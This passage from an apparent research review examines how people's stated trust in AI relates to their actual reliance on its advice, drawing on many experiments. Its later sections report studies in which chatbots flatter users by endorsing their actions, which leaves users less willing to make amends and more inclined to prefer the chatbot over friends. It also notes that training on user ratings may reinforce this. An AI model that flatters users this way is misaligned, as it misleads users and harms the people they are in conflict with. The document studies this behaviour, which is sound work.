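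Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly people who do small online tasks for money. Experienced professionals might notice mistakes that novices miss, or have more confidence in their own judgement. In seven of the studies, researchers simulated the AI by preparing its advice in advance. This let them control when the advice was wrong, but the mistakes may not resemble those of a real system.

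Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative one and six with no clear effect. Offering a second opinion tended to help, as did "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they take advice, for example by making them wait for it. Showing how uncertain the AI was often made no difference, and the same was true of explanations based on examples or highlighted features.

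These counts are a poor guide to what improves reliance, because they combine attempts to improve it with circumstances that affect it. The negative group, for example, includes difficult tasks and a bad first impression of the system. The studies also differed in their tasks and formulas.

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers rarely measured whether people lose skills or a sense of control by relying on AI, and that few followed how reliance developed over time. These gaps are the more serious ones for anyone interested in harm.

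### Too much reliance, or reliance at the wrong times?

A person can follow an AI as often as they should and still do badly, by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in how often people follow the AI from errors in which cases they follow it. It compares people with an imaginary ideal decision-maker who knows, from everything visible in each case, how likely the AI and the human are to be right, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

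The method uses four scores:

- The *baseline* is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. In the example it is 80.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. If they can tell every case apart, they follow the AI in the 30 cases where only it is right and the person in the 10 where only the person is right. With the 50 cases where both are right, this makes 90.
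- The *constrained benchmark* is the best that the ideal decision-maker could do while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The *actual score* is what the real person achieved, which is 78.

Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

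"Discrimination" here means telling good advice from bad. In the example, the person followed the AI in 30 of 40 disagreements, which is the ideal number. The constrained benchmark is therefore 90, and the whole 12-point shortfall is discrimination loss. For someone who always followed the AI, the whole shortfall would come from following it too often.

| | The person in the example | Someone who always follows the AI |
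|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements in which they follow the AI | 75% | 100% |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Constrained benchmark | 90 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0 ÷ 10 = 0 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 | 0 ÷ 10 = 0 |

Their scores are almost the same, but they need different help. The first person needs some way to recognise the AI's mistakes. Warning them to trust it less would not address this, because they already follow it the right number of times.

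Guo and colleagues found the same problem when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school entrance test. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. Participants did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, which a single trust score would not reveal either.

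They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering the participants' own answers. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to less discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, but reliance loss was similar.

The method depends heavily on the benchmark. A score of 90 assumes that each case contains some clue to who is right. If there were no clues, the ideal policy would be to follow the AI every time, and the person in the example would be relying on it too little. Researchers don't know exactly how much the available information reveals, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper estimate, which treats every case as distinguishable, and a lower one, which groups similar cases together. They also acknowledge that their definition only fits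 a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it would not fit the woman who valued her flat halfway between the two.

### Does the experiment change what people do?

Committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment with the X-ray, while others had to make a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis. They also found the AI less useful.

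If this is generally true, two-step experiments underestimate how much people rely on systems that give advice immediately, as chatbots do. But the evidence is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people who answered before seeing the advice relied less on wrong advice, and another that found no effect. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. But the clinicians who saw it first did 8.9 percentage points better on final diagnoses and next steps.

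Order can matter outside medicine too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people more when shown before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). Two people with the same opinion of an AI could therefore have different RAIR scores because one is more confident in her own answers.

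Two-step experiments measure whether advice changes people's minds, but people often use chatbots before they have made up their minds. The man with the sore back, for example, may have asked because he had no first answer. Records of real conversations don't solve this problem, because they seldom show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

Low stakes are another weakness. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants a bonus of 12 cents for each correct answer, so a perfect score on 16 reviews would have added less than €2 to a fixed payment of €5.83. Jacovi and colleagues want researchers to check that participants have something to lose, and by that standard this is weak evidence about trust. Low stakes may also exaggerate over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people are less likely to over-rely when a correct answer matters more to them, and in the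 study of veterinary radiologists, the order of advice made little difference to critical or life-threatening findings.

The share of wrong advice can also be unrealistically high. The AI that judged hotel reviews was 86% accurate overall, but Schemmer and colleagues selected equal numbers of its right and wrong verdicts because they needed enough mistakes to calculate RSR. Outside the experiment, users would see far fewer mistakes and might stop looking for them.

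Advice can influence even people who don't follow it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Participants chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers recorded whether each choice matched a plan that the AI had mentioned, was close to one, or was neither. Participants moved towards the plans that the AI mentioned about as much when its advice was poor as when it was good. But when the advice was poor, choosing a nearby treatment helped preserve the quality of their decisions. A simple count of agreement would have counted those participants as ignoring the AI.

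### When no answer is correct

RAIR, RSR and most measures of over-reliance require a correct answer. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job or forgive a friend, researchers have no correct answer they could use for scoring. They can still measure agreement, switching and the weight of advice, but these only show that a person changed their mind, not why. A woman who changes her mind about a job after talking to a chatbot may have deferred to it, or it may have reminded her of something she cares about.

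*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) studies decisions that have several defensible answers. It separately measures how far people's decisions change, what they think of the AI and whether they recognise its influence. Together, these measures could be more informative than a switch fraction, because someone who changes a personal decision without noticing the AI's influence has less chance to question it.

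Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, looked at the reasons behind advice as well as the recommendation. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one example, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, three AI advisors might reply as follows:

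| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | How often participants chose this kind of advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's decision and reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | Take the promotion | The extra money will help you care for them | 40% |

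When asked which advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants most often picked the one that started from their own values and reached the opposite conclusion. If this reflects what people want, agreement is a poor measure of how much they value advice, since they may seek out an advisor for an alternative to their own view.

But Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask what they would do, so some participants who seemed to choose a dissenting advisor may have agreed with its recommendation. The preference also disappeared when people considered using the advisors for new tasks.

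Participants were less willing to use any of the three advisors when the AI had a larger role. For tasks such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, they rejected all three 12% of the time if they would only consult the advisor, but 38% of the time if it would act for them. The tasks were the same, so the difference probably reflects how much control people would give up. Someone could therefore be happy to hear an AI's opinion and still refuse to depend on it.

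All these choices were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues measured which advisor people picked, not whether they followed its advice. To study reliance on personal advice, researchers would have to record what people intended before the conversation and what they did afterwards. They could also ask months later whether people still stood by the decision and regarded it as their own.

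## Studies that record both what people say and what they do

If a trust questionnaire has criterion validity, people who score high on it should follow an AI system's advice more often than people who score low. Some researchers have tested this by recording trust scores and reliance in the same study.

### Do people with higher trust scores rely more?

On average, people who report more trust in an automated system rely on it only slightly more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gathered published studies in which people rated their trust in an automated system and researchers recorded how often those people used the system or agreed with it. The 25 correlations between trust and reliance, from ten publications, average 0.15, which means that differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in reliance.

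The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, partly because many of the samples were small. The highest comes from a sample of six people and the lowest from a sample of 18. The largest sample, of 360 people, produced correlations of 0.30 for a less automated system and 0.09 for a more automated one. The average may be slightly too high, because one publication gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a nonsignificant one. The publications date from 1992 to 2022, so they provide no direct evidence about today's chatbots.

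More recent studies of AI advice have also had mixed results. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which is about fact-checking with AI, reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust and how often they agreed with the AI. But the study compared three versions of the system, which explained their verdicts differently, and the correlation within each version was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These results are compatible only if average trust and agreement differed greatly between versions. The overall correlation would then show that some versions produced both more trust and more agreement, not that people who trusted the AI more relied on it more. The published results may also contain a mistake, since two of the three negative correlations are identical.

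Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on a budget for an invented flood-barrier project. Participants read that experts recommended setting money aside for risks, then approved or rejected the idea. After talking to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, they decided again. Depending on the assistant's style, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it.

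Participants also completed questionnaires on their emotional trust in the assistant and their trust in its competence. Only trust in competence predicted the final decision (standardised effect 0.209). Among otherwise similar people who had made the same first decision, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in competence was about a fifth of a standard deviation further towards rejecting the budget.

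This is weak evidence that trust causes reliance, because participants rated their trust after deciding. Someone who had just sided with the assistant might have called it competent to justify the choice. The decision was also imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose. Emotional trust may matter more than it seems to, because the two trust scores had a correlation of about 0.77, which makes it hard to separate their links to the decision statistically.

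The link between trust and reliance can differ even between parts of one task. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people who trusted an AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers about which food was the source of carbohydrates. But trust did not correlate significantly with accepting its right answers to that question, or with relying on the AI in the overall decision.

### Trust reported just before a decision

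Trust changes with experience, so a rating taken at the end of an experiment may not match how much someone trusted the AI when making a particular decision. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore asked participants to rate their trust after each of 30 decisions and compared each rating with what the same person did next. Sixty people with university degrees answered school science questions, half with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and half with an overconfident one. A separate group of 20 doctors diagnosed invented patients.

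Participants answered each question before and after seeing the AI's prediction and confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. The researchers checked whether participants who initially disagreed with the AI on the next question switched to its answer.

Trust predicted the next decision well. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. The correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups of participants.

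Those correlations measure something different from Patton's average of 0.15, so they don't necessarily contradict it. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust level, calculated the share of switches at each level, and correlated the levels with the shares. This removes most of the unpredictability of individual decisions. If people made 300 decisions at three levels of trust, for example, the correlation would be calculated from three pairs of numbers instead of 300.

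| Trust rating | Decisions | Switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 8 | 100 | 60 |

The ratings have a correlation of 1 with the three shares, but only 0.16 with the 300 individual decisions. Trust can therefore have a regular effect on average and still predict poorly what one person will do next. The grouping also mixes changes within a person with differences between people, because someone who is always suspicious contributes many decisions at low levels of trust.

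In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason used the ratings to decide when to show people explanations. Showing an explanation that supported the AI's answer only when a person's trust was below 5 reduced under-reliance in those low-trust moments by 13% to 31%. Showing reasons why the AI might be wrong only when trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance in high-trust moments by 10% to 23%. Showing either kind of explanation every time generally helped less. The researchers then tried to estimate trust from how people interacted with the AI instead of using the ratings, but the estimates were too inaccurate to identify moments of high or low trust.

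### Comparing systems instead of people

Trust scores may be better at predicting which systems people will rely on than at predicting which people will rely on a given system. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also reviewed experiments that varied the accuracy of automation. Greater accuracy raised both trust and reliance, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A company that used trust scores to predict how much more people would rely on an improved product could therefore overestimate the increase.

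*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar match between ratings and behaviour. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, so the first four conversations gave the advisor a good or bad record. The fifth tested whether people would still change their minds.

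In one of these experiments, 263 people talked to either GPT-5 or another person. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. People also rated it as more reliable when it had the better record. A better record made little difference to how often human advisors persuaded people (51% against 45%), and ratings of their reliability did not differ significantly either.

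What people said matched what they did less closely when they never learned the correct answers. In another experiment, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' ratings of the two assistants differed significantly on deceptiveness but not on reliability. Some people may have sensed that something was wrong without acting on it. Most chatbot users are closer to this situation than to the experiments with immediate feedback, because nobody tells them after each conversation whether the advice was right.

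Trust ratings can also differ between systems that people rely on equally. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people considered some automated aids more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

### Relying on AI without trusting it

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, which they criticised for inventing facts and being bad at maths. But they said they used AI far more, because they were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a teacher. AI was also available at night, and one student who called it terrible at maths said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

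Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers asked students about their habits rather than observing them. But the interviews suggest that a low trust score may be falsely reassuring, because a student who has stopped asking teachers for help could score low on every trust questionnaire and still depend on a chatbot every day.

A larger experiment found a similar gap in individual decisions. In *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), 112 people in the United States predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. They then saw a model's prediction, made a final choice, and rated how much they had relied on the model and how much they trusted its prediction for that person. Reliance ratings were 33% higher when people had switched to the model's answer than when they had not, but trust ratings were only 5.5% higher.

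When people were confident in their own answer, they reported 7.8% less reliance on the model but 5% more trust in it. Perhaps they did not need the model's help but approved of it for confirming what they already thought. Both ratings are self-reports, and there were too few switches for a proper statistical test of the first result. But it is hard to explain why the ratings moved in opposite directions if trust and reliance are the same thing.

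### Why the correlation is often low

Many studies compare a general attitude with a specific act. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. A woman who trusts a chatbot may reject its directions to her own house because she knows the way. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by averaging many decisions or by asking about trust in a particular answer. But this mismatch cannot fully explain the gap between what people say and what they do, because Papantonis and Belle asked about each prediction and still found a gap.

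Reliance also depends on how well people think they could do without the system. In Patton's experiments on managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Suppose Ana rates her trust at 6 and her self-confidence at 7, while Ben rates his trust at 4 and his self-confidence at 2. Ben trusts the system less than Ana, but he would probably use it more. If a study includes many people like Ana and Ben, the correlation between trust and reliance could be close to zero even though trust affects everyone's choices.

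Self-confidence also mattered in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In one of them, the odds that the advisor would persuade someone fell by about a quarter for each additional ten percentage points of confidence the person had in their first answer. Patton found that how hard people felt they were working also affected their use of automation, and the students interviewed by Pal and colleagues used AI because it was private and always available. Knowledge of AI may affect trust and behavior differently. In the flood-barrier study, participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

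Another possible cause is inconsistency in the behavioural scores. A questionnaire with several similar items usually has high scale reliability, but a reliance score may come from a handful of decisions, or just one. Someone who follows the advice on three questions out of five might follow it on one out of five the next day without any change in attitude. Such random variation weakens any correlation with trust, an effect called *attenuation*. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for it:

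observed correlation = true correlation × √(scale reliability of trust score × scale reliability of reliance score)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.50. The trust score has a scale reliability of 0.94, like the trust items of the TPA scale, and the reliance score has one of 0.40. Researchers would then expect to observe a correlation of about 0.31:

0.50 × √(0.94 × 0.40) = 0.50 × 0.61 = 0.31

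Researchers could reduce the problem by recording more decisions. According to a standard formula for lengthening a test, six times as many comparable decisions would raise the scale reliability of the reliance score from 0.40 to 0.80, and the expected correlation from 0.31 to 0.43. They could estimate the scale reliability in their own data by checking whether people who often follow the AI on odd-numbered questions also do so on even-numbered ones.

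Attenuation probably does not explain all of Patton's result. With the same two scale reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true one of 0.24. For a true correlation of 0.50 to appear as 0.15, the reliance scores would need a scale reliability of about 0.10, meaning they were almost entirely noise.

### Invalid questionnaires or different constructs?

One main interpretation of the gap between trust scores and reliance is that the questionnaires are invalid, because they measure something like a favourable impression that has little to do with whether people will put themselves at risk. The other is that the questionnaires do measure trust, but trust is only one cause of reliance, so researchers should not expect the two to match. Scharowski and colleagues defend the second view, arguing that attitudes make behaviour more or less likely but don't determine it. They advise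 researchers to measure both attitudes and behaviour.

A low correlation alone fits either interpretation. The following results would help to decide between them.

| Possible result | Interpretation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Trust scores still fail to predict reliance when researchers ask about the specific task, record many decisions with real stakes and account for self-confidence and workload | The questionnaires are invalid |
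| The correlation rises clearly under those conditions | Trust and reliance are different constructs |
| A more attractive design raises trust scores but changes nothing that people do, including how often they check answers | The questionnaires are invalid |
| A tight deadline makes people rely on a system more without changing their trust in it | Trust and reliance are different constructs |

The existing evidence mostly supports treating trust and reliance as different constructs. Trust ratings rise when a system becomes more accurate, and they predict the next decision in the experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason. Self-confidence can raise trust while lowering reliance, which is easier to explain if the ratings measure a real attitude with its own causes. However, no study described here combines all the conditions in the first row of the table.

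A weakness of this view is that no behaviour could count against a questionnaire if researchers can blame every mismatch on convenience or self-confidence. To avoid this, researchers need to say in advance what trust should predict. Checking is a good candidate, because people who have to use a system they distrust can still verify its answers. One participant in *Show me the evidence* said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

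Patton found some support for this idea in studies that tracked people's eyes. People who trusted automation more spent less time looking at it, with an average correlation of −0.31. That is stronger than the correlation between trust and reliance, but it comes from two studies with a total of 41 people. If larger studies confirm it, a high trust score could be a better sign that people have stopped checking the automation than that they are following its advice.

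Researchers can also hide the disagreement by renaming what they measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contains the same correlations as *Show me the evidence*, including the 0.425, but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust. The figure then describes how well people's impression of their own reliance matches their actions, rather than how an attitude relates to behaviour. Renaming the score does not establish whether the questionnaire measures trust or people's impression of their own reliance.

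### Asking language models whether they trust each other

AI agents increasingly work together, so researchers have begun to compare what language models say about trust with how they treat other models. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (2025), Buyl, Fettach and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all now several generations old. They paired each model with a copy of itself and tried 24 ways of building trust, such as having the two make small talk or telling one that it had worked with the other for a long time.

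The researchers then used three kinds of measure. They gave the model 18 questions from a trust scale for people in close relationships, asked how much money it would invest with its partner, and checked whether it changed its answer to a disputed question when the partner argued against it. Measures of the same kind correlated well. But the correlations between different kinds ranged from low to strongly negative, so a method that raised questionnaire scores might have no effect on investments or even reduce them.

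After small talk, DeepSeek-V3 became much easier to persuade with the same arguments, but its questionnaire answers barely changed. Sycophancy may have distorted other models' answers, because the partner they were rating asked the questions ("Do I behave in a consistent manner?"), and a model that tends to please would answer yes.

These correlations come from language models and compare ways of building trust rather than individuals, so they do not show that questionnaires are invalid for humans. They do suggest that developers who want to know whether one AI agent could manipulate another would learn more by having it try than by asking the target whether it trusts its partner.

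## Experiments on how AI affects relations between people

Bad advice from a chatbot can harm people other than the user. If a man asks whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding and the chatbot sides with him, he may never apologise to her. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models side with their users and how this affects users' willingness to make amends. They cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for advice about relationships.

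### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts and calculated the *action endorsement rate*, which is how often a model approves of what the user did or plans to do. They left out responses that took no clear side:

action endorsement rate = approving responses ÷ (approving responses + disapproving responses)

| Prompts | Number | Average for the models | Average for humans |
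|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Posts on the online forum Reddit by people whom other users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | Not measured |

The technology news site The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins "unfortunate".

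The best-known figure from the study is that models approve of users' actions 49% more often than humans do. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives it as "49 percent more likely", which would mean a rate of about 58%. But the study's chart shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39%, so the figure seems to be in percentage points. If so, the models approved more than twice as often as humans. (The average is 48 in the chart and 49 in the summary.)

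The rates depend on how the researchers chose and counted the responses. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked only posts whose writers had lost the vote. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that the models had to answer these posts with only a verdict, which chatbots rarely do in conversation. For the advice requests, the typical model took a clear side in only 885 of 3,027 responses, so the 87% covers less than a third of its responses. Models also approved much more often than humans under other ways of counting. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

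### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had done something that Reddit users condemned but GPT-4o approved of. They read either an approving reply or one that told them they were in the wrong, and wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The other varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the reply, although AI had written all of them.

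In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and half to a critical one.

Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a score for willingness to repair the conflict, and used the MDMT to measure trust in performance and in morality. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on scales of about seven points, when the AI approved of the participant's behaviour.

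| Rating | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in performance | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

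All these differences are statistically significant. The most realistic experiment had the smallest effects on people's view of the conflict. Going by the published percentages, willingness to repair a real conflict averaged about 4.9 out of 7 after people used the critical chatbot and 4.4 after they used the sycophantic one, so both groups still leaned towards making amends.

The messages participants wrote about the imagined conflicts are closer to behaviour than ratings are. In them, about 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. One possible reason is that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

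A warm tone made no significant difference to people's judgements of the conflict. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI rather than a human had written it, but its influence on their judgements did not differ significantly. Their trust in its morality, for example, was 1.09 points lower.

### Why a trust score would reward the sycophantic model

If a company tests two versions of a chatbot that differ like those in the live experiment, and releases the one users trust more, it will choose the sycophantic one, which scores higher on both kinds of trust. That version also scores higher on users' intention to return, so checking this second commercial measure would lead to the same choice. The company would see its mistake only if it also asked users about the people they had quarrelled with.

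Training can have the same effect without anyone choosing a version. Developers train models partly to produce responses that users rate highly. If users give higher ratings to responses that take their side, training makes the model more sycophantic, which raises its ratings further. Cheng and colleagues suspect this has already happened.

The experiments with imagined conflicts are the better evidence that the extra trust was misplaced, because participants gave more trust to the reply that contradicted the human consensus about who was in the wrong.

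Users may not notice when a model is sycophantic. Stanford University (2026), where most of the team worked, gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model took his side in neutral, almost academic language, replying that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. According to the preprint, participants praised the sycophantic chatbot's objectivity about as often as the critical one's.

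People who rated the source of the reply as more objective were more affected by sycophancy. A high rating for objectivity might therefore be a warning sign when a chatbot gives personal advice. But the researchers didn't randomize how objective the source seemed, so people may have rated it as objective because they had accepted the reply.

A developer could publish the action endorsement rate next to the trust score. If both rose from one version to the next, the extra trust might come from flattery. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring such tests before a model's release.

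### Was it the flattery or the criticism?

According to the preprint, the researchers told one chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Every participant talked to one of these two chatbots, and neither was neutral, so the experiment can't show which one changed people's minds.

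If people who had talked to no chatbot would have averaged 4.9 for willingness to repair the conflict, the sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference. If they would have averaged 4.4, the sycophantic chatbot changed nothing, and the critical chatbot made people more willing to apologise. The trust results are ambiguous in the same way, because people may have given lower ratings to a chatbot that condemned them for eight rounds.

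The published version added the experiment on whether a human or an AI had written the reply, but this experiment also compared approval with disapproval, so it still lacked a neutral comparison. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that people often took "neutral" responses as approval.

It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor ones. The critical chatbot blamed everyone, including any participants who had done nothing wrong and could reasonably have refused to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, but they put no real relationships at risk.

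All three experiments also measured people's intentions after a single session. Someone who felt justified then might still apologise a few days later, after talking to a friend. Nobody asked the other people in the conflicts whether they ever received an apology or still wanted one.

In July 2026, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study, titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the comparison between models and humans. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes his objection that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter. Meng added that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic and be less useful.

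In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared AI with people who had no stake in the conflict, since many users expect AI to be neutral. The results were similar when they used judgements from paid online workers. They said it is still unknown whether close friends would take the user's side as often as AI does.

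Meng's objection to the endorsement rates is a good one, but it has little bearing on the experiments. If friends flattered people as much as AI does, AI would be no worse than a friend, but its flattery could still make people less willing to apologise. How much friends flatter people would matter for estimating the harm to society, which depends on whose advice the chatbot replaces. A man who would otherwise have asked his most loyal friend may lose little by asking a chatbot, while one who would have talked to the sister he quarrelled with loses the chance to hear her side.

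### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

A later set of experiments included a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, recruited 3,075 people in the United States for five studies. The researchers made GPT-4o neutral by having it write a response and then removing any approving language in a second step.

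An additional experiment with 1,099 people compared the sycophantic and neutral chatbots after a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism may have caused part of the difference in the earlier live experiment. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people can become less willing to apologise to someone without blaming them more.

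The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or critical chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
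| Preference for advice from close friends and family over the chatbot | Weaker by 0.37 points |
| How much better understood people felt by others than by the chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| How well understood people felt by others | No significant difference |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Their friends seemed no less understanding than before, but the chatbot now seemed almost as understanding. The narrowing gap between the two statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction, though the researchers could not randomly assign the gap itself.

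The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the sycophantic chatbot might have lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one might have raised it. It is unclear which happened because the questions about social contact were in the weekly surveys, and the group without a chatbot completed surveys only at the beginning and end. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical approval was likely to do harm, so everyday use could have a weaker effect.

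People who trusted AI advice more at the start did not shift more than others toward preferring the sycophantic chatbot to friends and family. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have predicted who was most likely to turn away from human advice.

In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The study measured choice rather than trust, but it strengthens the argument about rewards, because users preferred the sycophantic chatbot even when a neutral one was available.

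### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Chatbot features other than sycophancy might also affect relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI on the effects of voice and subject matter. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

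Only some of the results come from random assignment.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter whether people use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice? | Random assignment | No significant effect |
| Does it matter whether conversations are personal, non-personal or open-ended? | Random assignment | No significant effect |
| Do people who choose to use the chatbot more fare worse? | Correlation | Yes, consistently |
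| Do people who trust the chatbot more fare worse? | Correlation | Yes, with more emotional dependence and problematic use |

The last row links a trust measure to interpersonal harm, but as in the survey by Sun and colleagues, the correlation doesn't show that trust caused the harm. Someone going through a divorce might trust a chatbot more and depend on it more because they need comfort. A correlation between heavy use and harm is just as ambiguous, since lonely people may have more time to talk.

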